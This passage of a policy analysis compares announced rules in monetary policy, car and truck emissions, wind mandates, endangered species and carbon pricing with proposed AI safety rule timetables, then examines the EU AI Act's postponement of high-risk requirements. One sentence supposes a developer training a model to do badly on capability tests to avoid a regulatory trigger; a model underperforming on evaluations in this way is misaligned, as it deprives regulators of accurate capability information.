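The result of Svensson's comparison also depends on the kind of announcement. A central bank knows far more than anyone else about how it intends to respond to inflation, but not necessarily more about what inflation will be in two years. An AI regulator is in a more extreme position because it knows its own intentions but may know much less than developers with unreleased models about when those models will be dangerous. A date based on the regulator's forecast of AI progress is therefore the part of a path most likely to mislead, particularly if developers mainly want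 to spend no more on safety than their rivals.

### Four causes of failure

All three banks forecast poorly, the Bank of England on hiring and the other two on inflation. But a poor forecast does much less damage when guidance depends on a condition rather than a date. Britain reached the threshold a year or more earlier than forecast, and the Bank only had to publish a new assessment. In Australia, people had planned around the date itself. Nobody can forecast AI capabilities several years ahead with much confidence, so an AI regulator should assume that its forecasts will be wrong and consider what happens to the path when they are.

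The main trouble in Britain was a badly chosen indicator. Unemployment was a familiar and reliable statistic, but it measured only part of the spare capacity that the committee cared about. The Australian bank instead chose a condition that was close to its real goal but hard to interpret. To explain when inflation would be "sustainably" within its target range, Lowe said in March 2021 that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year. Many commentators took this as a wage target and were confused about which wage figures counted. Some later thought the bank had raised its rate too late because it was waiting for those figures. The bank concluded that it should have stated a condition for inflation alone. If a regulator illustrates a vague AI trigger with a specific test score, developers could easily treat the score as the trigger.

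Australians heard a condition as a promise because a date is easier to remember than a list of economic conditions. The Reserve Bank of Australia cites research finding that guidance which mixes dates and conditions runs a high risk of being misread, because the press and markets concentrate on the date. The invented table of AI requirements has the same problem, since each step has both. Unlike Australia's "2024", which was a forecast, a backstop date is a real deadline, but a developer may still read "1 January 2029" as the date when the rule starts and feel cheated if models meet the trigger in 2027. The regulator could reduce this risk by always showing, next to the backstop date, its current estimate of when the trigger will be met, and by revising that estimate on a fixed schedule so that a revision is not treated as news in itself.

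The last cause, reluctance to change course, is the hardest to remove because it is closely related to what makes a promise useful. In Eggertsson and Woodford's theory, a central bank must keep its rate low for a while after it would prefer to raise it. A bank doing this looks much like one that is slow to admit a mistake, both to outsiders and perhaps to its own officials. Stated limits help to distinguish the two. With a knockout at 2.5% inflation, officials have decided in calmer times how much inflation they will tolerate to keep their promise, and they can abandon the guidance at that point without breaking that promise. The Australian board had no such limit for its yield target, and agreed afterwards that it should have discussed in advance what to do if the target lost credibility quickly.

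## Do firms prepare, wait or rush when a rule is announced years ahead?

An AI developer facing a future safety rule has to build something, like a carmaker facing a future exhaust limit, whereas most people who respond to a central bank's guidance trade bonds or borrow money. Environmental regulators have announced such limits years in advance since the 1960s, and economists have studied what firms did in the meantime. Some firms developed the technology the rule required, some put off investing because they doubted the rule would last, and some rushed to do as much of the restricted activity as they could before the rule took effect.

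### Carmakers and the catalytic converter

In the 1960s, California required pollution controls on new cars only after a minimum number of developers had shown that their devices could meet a set emissions level at a reasonable cost. Because the requirement was conditional on these devices being developed, a carmaker that didn't want it had little reason to develop one. California eventually abandoned this approach and began setting standards before the technology to meet them existed.

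The US Congress did the same in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Dissatisfied with the lack of progress, it wrote emission limits, deadlines and an enforcement programme into the law, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association for makers of emission controls. No technology at the time could meet the act's standards. Economists call such laws technology-forcing, and Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation, considers this one probably the most famous in US history.

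The act let carmakers choose how to comply. The government later delayed the deadline, but according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), carmakers still introduced the two-way catalytic converter in 1975 and the three-way converter in 1981. A two-way converter removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from exhaust, and a three-way converter also removes nitrogen oxides.

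*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) uses this episode as a case study of how to make such laws work. As evidence, the episode lacks a comparison group, because every company selling cars in the United States faced the same law. Still, it is hard to believe that carmakers would have fitted converters to nearly every car without the law, because a converter costs the buyer money and almost all the benefit of the cleaner air goes to other people.

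Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, find that new US vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than new vehicles did in 1967, when standards began. But that drop reflects half a century of successive standards, so it can't show how much the 1970 announcement achieved.

The delays can't show whether carmakers were stalling or had honestly run out of time, but they kept working. They did so because none could be sure of getting an extension, and a company without a converter would have been in serious trouble if a rival had one. So a path can lead firms to prepare even if its dates slip, as long as they expect something close to the announced requirement to take effect.

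### When waiting is cheaper

A firm that doubts a rule may do better to wait for more news. Suppose that preparing now costs C, and that preparing later, once the firm knows whether the rule is coming, costs C + d because it has to hurry. If the rule arrives with probability p, waiting costs p(C + d) on average. The firm should wait if this is less than C, that is, if p is below

C / (C + d).

If C is 4 and d is 2, the firm prepares early only if it thinks the rule is more than two thirds likely. If d is 8, as in the earlier example, the threshold falls to one third. So firms will do little early work on safeguards they can add cheaply at the last minute, even if the promise of a rule is fairly believable, and this does no harm if the safeguards aren't needed sooner.

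The clearest evidence on waiting comes from US electricity. Many states passed renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity suppliers to get a certain share of their power from sources such as wind. A wind farm takes many years to pay for itself, so an investor has to believe that the mandate will last. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, found that these mandates drew less investment in states that had reversed earlier energy policy.

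After the mandates, New Jersey added an average of 3 megawatts a year, Connecticut 4 and New York 222, according to Fabrizio's slides *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011). These raw figures don't measure the effect of past reversals, because New York is also much bigger and has more room for wind farms. The comparison between states has a similar weakness, because a state that reverses its policies may also have slower permits or stronger local opposition, and investors could be reacting to those.

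Two other studies give similar evidence. Texas passed a mandate in 1999 that led to a target of 5,880 megawatts by 2015, and had far exceeded it by 2010. Ontario announced in 2003 that it wanted 2,700 megawatts by 2010, and barely reached half. Holburn (2012) argues that higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one reason for the gap, but with only two places to compare, many other differences could explain it. *The impact of policy and uncertainty on innovation in the wind industry* covers a larger group of European countries. It finds more innovation where governments were more committed to wind power, but commitment had less effect where policy was more uncertain.

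Britain's end date for new petrol cars shows how quickly a path can change. In 2017 the government said that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2040. In 2020 it moved the date to 2035 and then to 2030. It went back to 2035 in September 2023, and in 2025 a new government returned to 2030 but let carmakers sell new hybrids until 2035. A carmaker that began designing a model in 2021 could have seen the date change twice before it built the first car.

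It is hard to tell how these changes affected investment, because Britain left the EU's single market and battery prices fell in the same period, and there is no way to observe what carmakers would have invested had the date stayed fixed. When the government moved the date in 2023, it also kept a separate set of yearly quotas, which required 22% of a manufacturer's new cars to be zero-emission in 2024, rising to 80% in 2030. The quotas gave carmakers a reason to keep preparing whatever they thought of the distant date.

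### Truck buyers beat the deadline

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted much stricter exhaust standards for heavy diesel trucks from model year 2007, including a 90% cut in permitted soot. The agency expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The standards covered only new trucks, so a haulage firm could avoid these costs by buying early.

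Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for such a rush in monthly truck sales from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season, then compared these predictions with actual sales around July 2007, which they take as the start of the rule. Firms bought about 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before, and about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer in the seven months after. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month, so the rush raised them by nearly a third. In all, firms brought forward about 30,000 purchases.

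When many new trucks enter the market at once, the price of carrying freight falls, and firms scrap their oldest trucks, which are also the dirtiest, because these no longer cover their running costs. This scrapping reduced the damage from the rush to buy new trucks. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, the rush could either raise or lower pollution overall.

The main weakness is again the lack of a comparison group. The oil price rose by 66% in 2007, and its effect is hard to separate from the rule's. The estimate for the months before the rule also depends on the window used. It is about 2,200 extra trucks a month with a five-month window and 7,400 with a six-month window.

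Interested parties disagree even more. NADA, the US car and truck dealers' association, cites a consultancy's estimate of 104,077 extra trucks. ERM (2022), a consultancy working for three environmental groups, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and reported that its sales and production results generally do not support a rush. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered and rejected light vehicles as a comparison group because oil prices and the economy affect buyers of heavy and light vehicles differently. A rush in 2007 seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

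Not every deadline causes a rush. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy-truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier deadline. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no similarly strong effect on sales around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. They suggest that the 2007 standard was different because its equipment cost the most and was unfamiliar, so buyers worried that it would break down. They also expect no rush before fuel-efficiency standards, because buyers who wait get a truck that saves money on fuel.

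### Exemptions for existing equipment

The truck rush was possible because of grandfathering, which means exempting whatever was on the market before the rule took effect. Regulators do this because refitting an old machine often costs more than building a new one to the standard. But an exemption makes old machines more valuable both before and after the deadline. When new trucks cost more, owners keep their old ones longer, which economists call the Gruenspecht effect.

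The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 and 1977 limited sulphur dioxide from new US coal plants but left the oldest plants without federal limits. Owners responded by keeping their old boilers running longer, and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. In 1990, twenty years after the first of these amendments, Congress had to pass another law to cover the old plants.

### Felling trees before the woodpecker arrives

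Firms can also act early to stop a rule from applying to them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of a protected animal living on the land, but may destroy the habitat before the animal arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner in North Carolina could keep it away by felling pines before they grew old. Protecting the habitat of a single colony could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

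Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, describe the owner's choice with a simple model. Let B be the value of the timber at the best time to cut it, A what the owner can earn from the land if the law forbids felling, h the cost of cutting too early, and p the probability that woodpeckers arrive and officials find them. Cutting now earns B − h. Waiting earns (1 − p)B + pA on average. The owner does better by cutting now if

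p(B − A) > h.

If the timber is worth 100, the land is worth 20 once restricted, and cutting early costs 10, the owner should cut as soon as the risk of restriction exceeds one in eight. An owner who doesn't care about woodpeckers therefore has reason to cut even when the rule is unlikely, provided that cutting early costs little.

To test this, Lueck and Michael took 1,199 randomly chosen private forest plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and counted the known woodpecker colonies nearby. The estimated chance that an owner felled a 50-year-old stand of pines between the surveys was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171. Owners near many colonies also felled their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger on average than owners near few. Lueck and Michael think this average difference probably reflects big changes by a few owners. If one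 owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

They estimate that owners felled between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of mature pine to avoid the law. Under ideal conditions, that forest could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also finds that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber.

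Owners should worry most about colonies within 5 miles, but the estimate for those colonies is too uncertain to show an effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that some plots that close were already under restrictions, so their owners could not cut. Studies also disagree about who responded. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, an earlier paper by Michael (1998), found a response among timber companies but not among other private owners.

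Landowners seem to have stopped felling trees early by the 1990s. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it in data from that decade. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor agreements, in which an owner protects the woodpeckers already on the land and in return faces no further restrictions if more arrive. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that these changes helped.

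The woodpecker rule was already in force, so it shows how landowners respond to a trigger they can influence rather than to a date. In 1999, when North Carolina regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area within a few months.

### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that announcing a future climate policy can raise emissions today, which he calls the green paradox. Suppose the government announces a carbon price of $20 a ton, starting in four years. Burning a ton of coal releases roughly two tons of carbon dioxide, so each ton sold after that date will carry an extra cost of about $40. At an interest rate of 5%, avoiding that cost is worth about $33 today. Mine owners therefore want to sell more coal before the carbon price starts. Their extra supply makes coal cheaper, and power stations burn more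 of it.

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested the idea on the November 1990 law that dealt with the old boilers. Its Acid Rain Program capped sulphur dioxide emissions from the dirtiest plants starting in January 1995. If the theory is right, coal should have become cheaper in the four years between, and these plants should have burned more of it and chosen coal with more sulphur.

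Coal bought outside long-term contracts was 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in the previous three years. But the plants facing the cap did not increase their coal use relative to other plants in the same states. The exception was plants that bought over 40% of their coal outside long-term contracts. Their coal use rose by about 14% to 17% relative to the other capped plants.

The coal these plants bought also became cleaner. From 1991, the sulphur in the coal they bought outside long-term contracts fell by roughly 5% to 7% relative to the comparison plants. The drop was larger in states where regulators made plants submit a compliance plan before the cap began. Most plants seem to have spent those four years preparing.

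The study's weakest evidence is on coal prices. Di Maria and colleagues compare capped and uncapped plants to study coal use and sulphur, but the 9% drop in price comes only from comparing years. The price was already low in 1989, and by 1994 it was back above its average before the law, though they suggest that a miners' strike caused the recovery. The plants also had little room to burn more coal before the cap began. Many already ran at full capacity, and four years is too short to make expanding an old plant worthwhile. Plants might respond differently in a country with spare capacity and a longer wait.

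Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found evidence for the paradox in a US climate bill that would have capped carbon emissions from 2013 but never passed. In April 2010, Senator Lindsey Graham unexpectedly withdrew from work on the bill over the weekend before its planned launch. Coal prices rose when the bill collapsed, which suggests that the expected cap had been pushing them down. In a 2013 working version, Lemoine put the rise in coal futures at $1.30 a ton and calculated that the prospect of the bill had acted like a subsidy of at least $0.60 for each ton of carbon dioxide from coal.

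In the published version, Lemoine attributes the response mainly to coal storage. An expected carbon price would make stored coal more expensive to burn later, so it encourages people to use coal now. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, about 0.2% of annual US emissions. The estimate rests on one weekend's news, and other events could have moved coal prices at the same time.

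In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) compared oil futures over many more days with a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the related House bill would become law. Oil futures fell when the odds rose, and Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised current oil use by about 2%. Lemoine had avoided prediction markets because few people traded in them and because bettors might have been watching energy prices.

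These results partly agree, since fuel prices reacted in all three studies. Most plants in the Acid Rain Program could not easily burn more coal, whereas anyone with a stockpile could use it sooner. The worst outcome is that the announced rule is never adopted, as happened with the Senate bill. In Lemoine's 2013 analysis, the bill would have reduced total emissions if it had passed, but because it failed, no later cuts offset the early rise.

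### What separates the three responses

| Rule | Does acting early escape it? | Can firms bring the activity forward? | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car exhaust limits, 1970 | Only for cars sold before the deadline | Hardly, since a factory can't make years of cars in advance | Carmakers prepared, but late |
| Renewable mandates | No | There is nothing to gain from it | Investors held back where the state had reversed earlier policy |
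| Truck exhaust limits, 2007 | Yes, for the life of the truck | By some months | Buyers rushed |
| Woodpecker habitat | Yes, while the pines stay young | By decades | Some owners felled early |
| Sulphur cap, 1995 | Yes, for coal burned before 1995 | Only with flexible contracts and spare capacity | Most plants prepared |

A firm rushes if it can move the activity forward and keep an advantage after the rule arrives. Lueck and Michael's formula applies to any such firm, which compares the cost of haste, h, with p times whatever the rule would otherwise cost it. Removing the exemption removes most of the gain from rushing. If the firm can't move the activity forward, h is effectively infinite.

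Whether a firm prepares or waits depends on how much its preparations would be worth without the rule and how much more it would cost to prepare late. A plant that has signed a contract for low-sulphur coal or a carmaker that has designed a catalytic converter gets little back if the government cancels the rule. Fuel-saving engines pay for themselves even without the rule, so a firm has less reason to wait before developing them.

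The authority's past conduct affects p, but a more credible authority doesn't always get more preparation, because a higher p also gives firms more reason to rush. Suppose preparing costs 4 now and 8 later, and a firm can also spend 3 on rushing to avoid costs of 6. Each is worthwhile once p exceeds one half. If the authority's record raises p from 0.3 to 0.9, the firm goes from doing neither to wanting both. Truck buyers in 2006 bought early because they believed the EPA. Before making its promises more believable, a regulator should check whether they give firms a reason to prepare, to rush, or both.

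Firms in the same industry may also respond differently. Engine makers had to prepare for the 2007 standards while their customers rushed to buy before the standards took effect. The engine makers had some reason to welcome the rush because it gave them a few months of excellent sales, though a slump followed.

### When to train, release or publish a model

None of these studies concerns software, so we can only infer how this would work for AI. An AI developer can bring some decisions forward much more easily than others.

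Training a large model is the hardest activity to bring forward because it takes months and needs computing capacity that the developer has usually assigned to other work. Like a power station already running at full output, the developer usually has little room to do more. It might start a few weeks early to qualify for an exemption, but it can't train its 2031 model in 2028. An exempt model also loses its value quickly, since a leading model can be out of date in a year, whereas a truck bought in 2006 could earn money for many years.

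Developers often improve an existing model instead of training a new one. If the improved version keeps the exemption for existing models, they would have the same reason to extend its life as the owners of old boilers. A regulator could prevent this by ending the exemption when a model gains a new capability, or after a fixed time. The EU AI Act gives special treatment to some systems already on the market.

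The release date of a finished model is much easier to move. Suppose step 1 of the invented table requires outside testing of every model released from 1 January 2028, and a developer expects to finish its own checks in mid-January. It could cut those checks short, release the model in December and avoid weeks of outside testing. This would be worse than the truck rush, because early truck purchases at least pushed the oldest trucks off the road, while an early release would put a less carefully tested model on the market without any similar benefit.

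This exemption is easy to remove for AI models. Refitting an old truck is expensive, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can send it for testing after release and add safeguards without a recall. If step 1 also required tests of models already on sale, say within three months, developers would gain almost nothing by releasing in December. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing standards in or rewarding early compliance, and either could work for AI. For example, developers that had a model tested in 2027 might get a faster review in 2028. Asking developers to file a plan well before the deadline might also help, judging by the power stations that had to file one.

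Publishing a model's weights is the AI developer's closest equivalent to felling a forest. Anyone can copy the weights once they are public, so a later rule can't in practice undo the release, even if the law contains no exemption for it. A company that earns its money by selling access to its model would lose a lot by giving it away, so its h is large. A company that already publishes its models has an h close to zero and may hurry to publish the next one if it expects a ban.

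The notice period in step 2 would make this easy. Once the regulator announced that models could help novices with dangerous laboratory work, developers would have six months to build secure storage for the models' weights, and in the meantime any of them could lawfully publish those weights. The regulator should split the requirement in two. Developers need the six months to secure their data centres, but a ban on publishing such weights could start on the day of the announcement because it requires no preparation.

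Even that would not cover the period before the announcement, when a developer might see from its own tests that the trigger was close. A developer that wanted to stay free to publish might also avoid running those tests, or train its model to do badly on them, much as the landowners kept their pines too young for woodpeckers.

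## What happened to the EU AI Act's dates and conditions?

The EU AI Act is the closest AI law has come so far to testing a conditional path. In 2024 European lawmakers fixed dates up to three years ahead for its requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested replacing one of the most important dates with a condition, less than nine months before that date arrived. Lawmakers rejected the condition and chose later dates. Their change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

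### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start in stages. Bans on a few practices, including some forms of social scoring, began on 2 February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs began on 2 August 2025, with extra duties for models above a threshold of computing power. The requirements for many "high-risk" systems were to start on 2 August 2026.

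A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may serve a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit or running critical infrastructure. Or it may be a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one. Firms had until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for this second group. A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. These rules mostly concern software for businesses and public services, so the firms they affect are often quite unlike the developers of the most capable models.

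The Act describes these duties in general terms. The EU relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, to turn them into concrete steps. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a firm following it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, a firm has to decide for itself what adequate data quality means, for example, and the authorities may later disagree.

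The standards were late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which would have given firms more than a year to apply them. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, with the rest still under development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still open for public comment in July 2026. National governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

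Central bankers would call 2 August 2026 calendar-based guidance. The date made sense only if firms had the standards well before then, but lawmakers had not written that condition into the Act.

### A start date that depended on readiness

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, would have made the condition explicit. The high-risk rules would have started a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that firms had enough support, such as standards or official guidelines, to comply. If the Commission never confirmed this, the rules would have started on a backstop date.

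| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |

Like the invented table of AI requirements, this has a trigger, a notice period and a backstop date. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the trigger was the Commission's decision that adequate support existed, not the publication of the standards.

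Suppose the proposal had become law on 27 July 2026, as the final version did. If the Commission had confirmed readiness that day, the rules for listed uses would have started in late January 2027. If it had never confirmed readiness, they would have started in December 2027. The start date for a firm selling recruitment software could therefore have varied by about ten months. If the firm needed a year to comply, six months' notice would have been too short. To be safe, it would have had to begin preparing in January 2026, before the proposal was law. With a fixed date of 2 December 2027, it could wait until December 2026 to begin.

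The Commission published no impact assessment for this plan. It called the changes technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But a later fixed date was an obvious alternative, and lawmakers settled on it within four months.

### Why lawmakers preferred fixed dates

The Commission's proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the Council supported fixed deadlines on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's committees did the same five days later. Both made the Commission's backstop dates the start dates. The full Parliament backed this by 569 votes to 45. It wanted fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to its press release *Artificial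 Intelligence Act*.

Businesses had asked for this. BVDW, a German association of digital companies, liked waiting for standards but complained that the backstop mechanism would create considerable uncertainty for planning, and it wanted a binding and foreseeable timetable. When the first amendments came out, the European Outdoor Group reported that FESI, a sporting goods federation, had also lobbied for "the removal of conditionality".

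This is consistent with Karnofsky's argument that conditions help companies plan, because his trigger is a capability of the company's own models, which the company can test and to some extent forecast. A seller of recruitment software can't do the same with the Commission's work, so a date is more useful to it.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU failed to agree in April but reached a deal in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. Their agreement became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. Its preamble still says that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the rules start on the new dates even if it doesn't.

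Choosing fixed dates probably reduced public protection very little. Under the conditional version, the rules would have applied sooner only if the Commission had declared readiness early, which for listed uses meant before 2 June 2027. With one standard published by October 2026, that would have been difficult unless the Commission was willing to rely on its own guidelines.

### Who would have decided that firms were ready?

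The main flaw in the proposed condition was that the Commission would have decided whether the standards and guidelines were adequate, even though it controlled much of that work. It had ordered the standards and set their deadlines, and a standard finished by the standards bodies had no legal effect until the Commission approved it. The Commission was also writing the official guidelines, and its proposal listed twelve sets still to come.

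A central bank also influences the unemployment rate it names in its guidance, but that rate is public, whereas firms would have had no published figure showing whether support for the AI Act was "adequate". The draft article, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) sets beside the original, did not name particular standards or set a minimum number of them. The preamble said only that the support "may include" standards, common specifications and guidelines. BVDW therefore wanted lawmakers to rule out starting the rules on the basis of guidelines alone.

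Firms would have had to predict the Commission's motives as well as its progress. The Commission could have declared readiness as soon as it had published some guidelines, to show that the Act worked, or waited for the last standard because of pressure from industry or national governments. Either decision would have been hard to challenge, because the text set no clear test for readiness.

Industry could have influenced the date too. Danish Standards describes one draft standard, on computer vision, that needed a new vote after the drafters dealt with comments from a public consultation. A firm that expected the rules to start when the standards were finished would have had a reason to submit more objections. The backstop dates limited how much it could gain this way, which is a good argument for having them.

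Step 1 of the invented table has a similar flaw, because its trigger depends on how many licences the regulator itself has issued. But anyone can count the licences, so a developer can see when two firms have one and a third firm has applied. Similarly, the EU could have named the standards that had to appear in the Official Journal before the notice period began. Firms could then have followed each draft through its consultation and votes, although they would still have had to guess how long the remaining steps would take.

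Firms still depend on the Commission even with fixed dates. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), welcomed the new timetable but warned that companies still rely on measures that officials have yet to finish. If the standards are late again, firms will know when the rules start but not exactly what they require.

### What firms did in the meantime

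Many firms had done little by the time the Commission proposed a delay. In Deloitte's *Umfrage AI Act* (2024), a survey of German companies published a month after the Act entered into force, 48.6% had not yet prepared for it intensively. Yet 35.7% felt well prepared, which suggests some companies either expected the rules to have little effect on them or didn't know what the rules involved.

A year later, the employment law firm Littler (2025) surveyed more than 400 executives, in-house lawyers and HR managers across Europe. Only 18% called their organisation very prepared for the Act. Another 20% said it was not at all prepared, the same share as in 2024, although the deadline for recruitment systems was now a year closer. The answers are self-assessments, and most employers use AI systems rather than build them, so the survey doesn't measure how prepared the sellers of these systems were.

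The lack of progress has at least two explanations. Firms may have been waiting for the standards, because work done without them might have to be redone, or they may have expected a postponement. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association had been leading industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. An attentive firm could have concluded well before November that the date might move. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and many firms probably had both reasons.

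The proposal then made planning harder for eight months, because the old date remained law while the Commission was arguing against it. A firm that needed eight months to comply by August 2026 had to decide whether to start in December 2025, five months before the deal. IAPP's newsletter *A view from Brussels time is of the high risk essence* warned early in 2026 that companies might have to wait for clarity while the negotiations went on. In a March statement to the German parliament, Kilian (2026) described considerable uncertainty among European technology companies about how to put the Act into practice. Even after the deal in May, the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) told employers they might still want to prepare for the original deadline.

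Under the earlier formula for waiting, firms had little reason to prepare early once they doubted the date. Few firms can have expected the rules to start in August 2026 after the Commission proposed a delay and both Parliament and the Council supported one. By the spring, waiting was reasonable, though risky for a firm that would have been breaking the law if the negotiations had collapsed.

In a study by Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, 93% of German companies affected by the Act expected implementing it to take fairly or very high effort. This is a better measure of companies' worry than of their preparation, but it suggests that many had a strong interest in a delay.

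It is harder to find out what happened to firms that had prepared early. None seems to have complained publicly that the delay left it worse off than its rivals. Their silence is weak evidence that they were content, since trade associations speak for all their members, most of whom had probably not finished preparing. A firm that had built its documentation and risk management will still need them in December 2027. If it spent €100,000 in time for August 2026, tying up that money for another 16 months costs it about €6,700 at 5% interest. It loses much more if the finished standards differ from what it built, or if customers choose a cheaper rival that hasn't yet spent anything on compliance.

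### Systems already on the market

The Act exempts high-risk systems that go on sale before the high-risk rules start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Regulation 2026/1744 explains that a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before the start date can keep selling units of the same "type and model" without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

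A company that launches a credit-scoring system on 1 December 2027 can sell identical copies to private banks for years without the documentation and risk management that the Act requires, while a competitor that launches two days later has to comply in full. The postponement also extended the exemption to systems for listed uses that go on sale in the 16 months after August 2026.

This gives firms a reason to rush, as truck buyers did before the 2007 exhaust standards. The incentive is stronger the longer a design can stay unchanged. A company that built its recruitment tool on a large language model will probably want to replace that model within a year or two, and the replacement could well count as a significant change. A simple credit-scoring formula or an AI component in a machine may go unchanged for much longer. Firms that sell to public authorities gain less from rushing, since providers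 and users of systems intended for those authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

The deadline is a year away, so it is too early to look for a rush in the figures. The exemption may do more harm after the deadline, when a company could put off improving an old system to keep it exempt, much as power companies kept their old boilers running. It could even put off changes that would make the system fairer or safer. A lot depends on what authorities count as a "significant" change. If they count small changes, they would discourage even useful repairs.

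Lawmakers handled another group of existing products better. From 2 August 2026, companies have to mark the output of generative AI systems as artificial. Those whose systems were already on sale got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add the marking. The Commission had proposed six. A company that hurried to launch in July therefore gained four months at most, which gave it little reason to release an unfinished product.

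### A sensible correction or a loss of credibility?

The postponement can be defended as a sensible correction on the grounds that firms could not fairly be expected to follow rules whose technical details did not exist. Rauer called the deal pragmatic for this reason. The delays in the standards are well documented and began before the Commission proposed to move the date.

Lawmakers mostly delayed the rules that needed the missing standards, as we would expect if missing standards were the reason for the delay. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models had already started on time. The duty to mark AI output also went ahead in August 2026, apart from the four extra months for existing systems. The length of the delay is harder to defend, because if the remaining standards arrive in late 2027, firms will have hardly any time to apply them before the rules start. This has already happened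 on a smaller scale with the marking and other transparency rules. Just before August 2026, Bitkom's president said the two-year transition had in effect given companies no time to prepare for them, because the main guidelines had only just come out.

The other reading is that the EU made a promise and broke it when keeping it became awkward, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The extension helped firms that had not prepared but gave nothing to those that had. The low levels of preparation in the surveys fit this reading. But the authorities were unprepared too, unlike the regulator in the earlier worked example. In the preamble to the final law, lawmakers blame the delay on late standards, late guidance and late appointments by national governments. They had an obvious reason to leave out lobbying, but the record shows that the standards, at least, were late.

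The weakening of the Act's rule on staff knowledge of AI received less attention, but it is better evidence of a credibility problem. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and this duty did not depend on a harmonised standard. Bitkom's study still found that 43% of German companies offered no AI training, although some of them may not use AI or may teach their staff in other ways. Regulation 2026/1744 then weakened the duty, so that companies need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge. Lawmakers argued that the original duty was unsuitable for many companies and a burden on small ones. That may be true, but a company that had spent money on thorough training to comply would have done better to wait.

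Lawmakers also used the same regulation to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply, little more than four months after the regulation was published. Nobody had announced this ban in 2024, and lawmakers added it after "nudification" apps had spread. Lawmakers can therefore tighten some rules suddenly even while they relax others.

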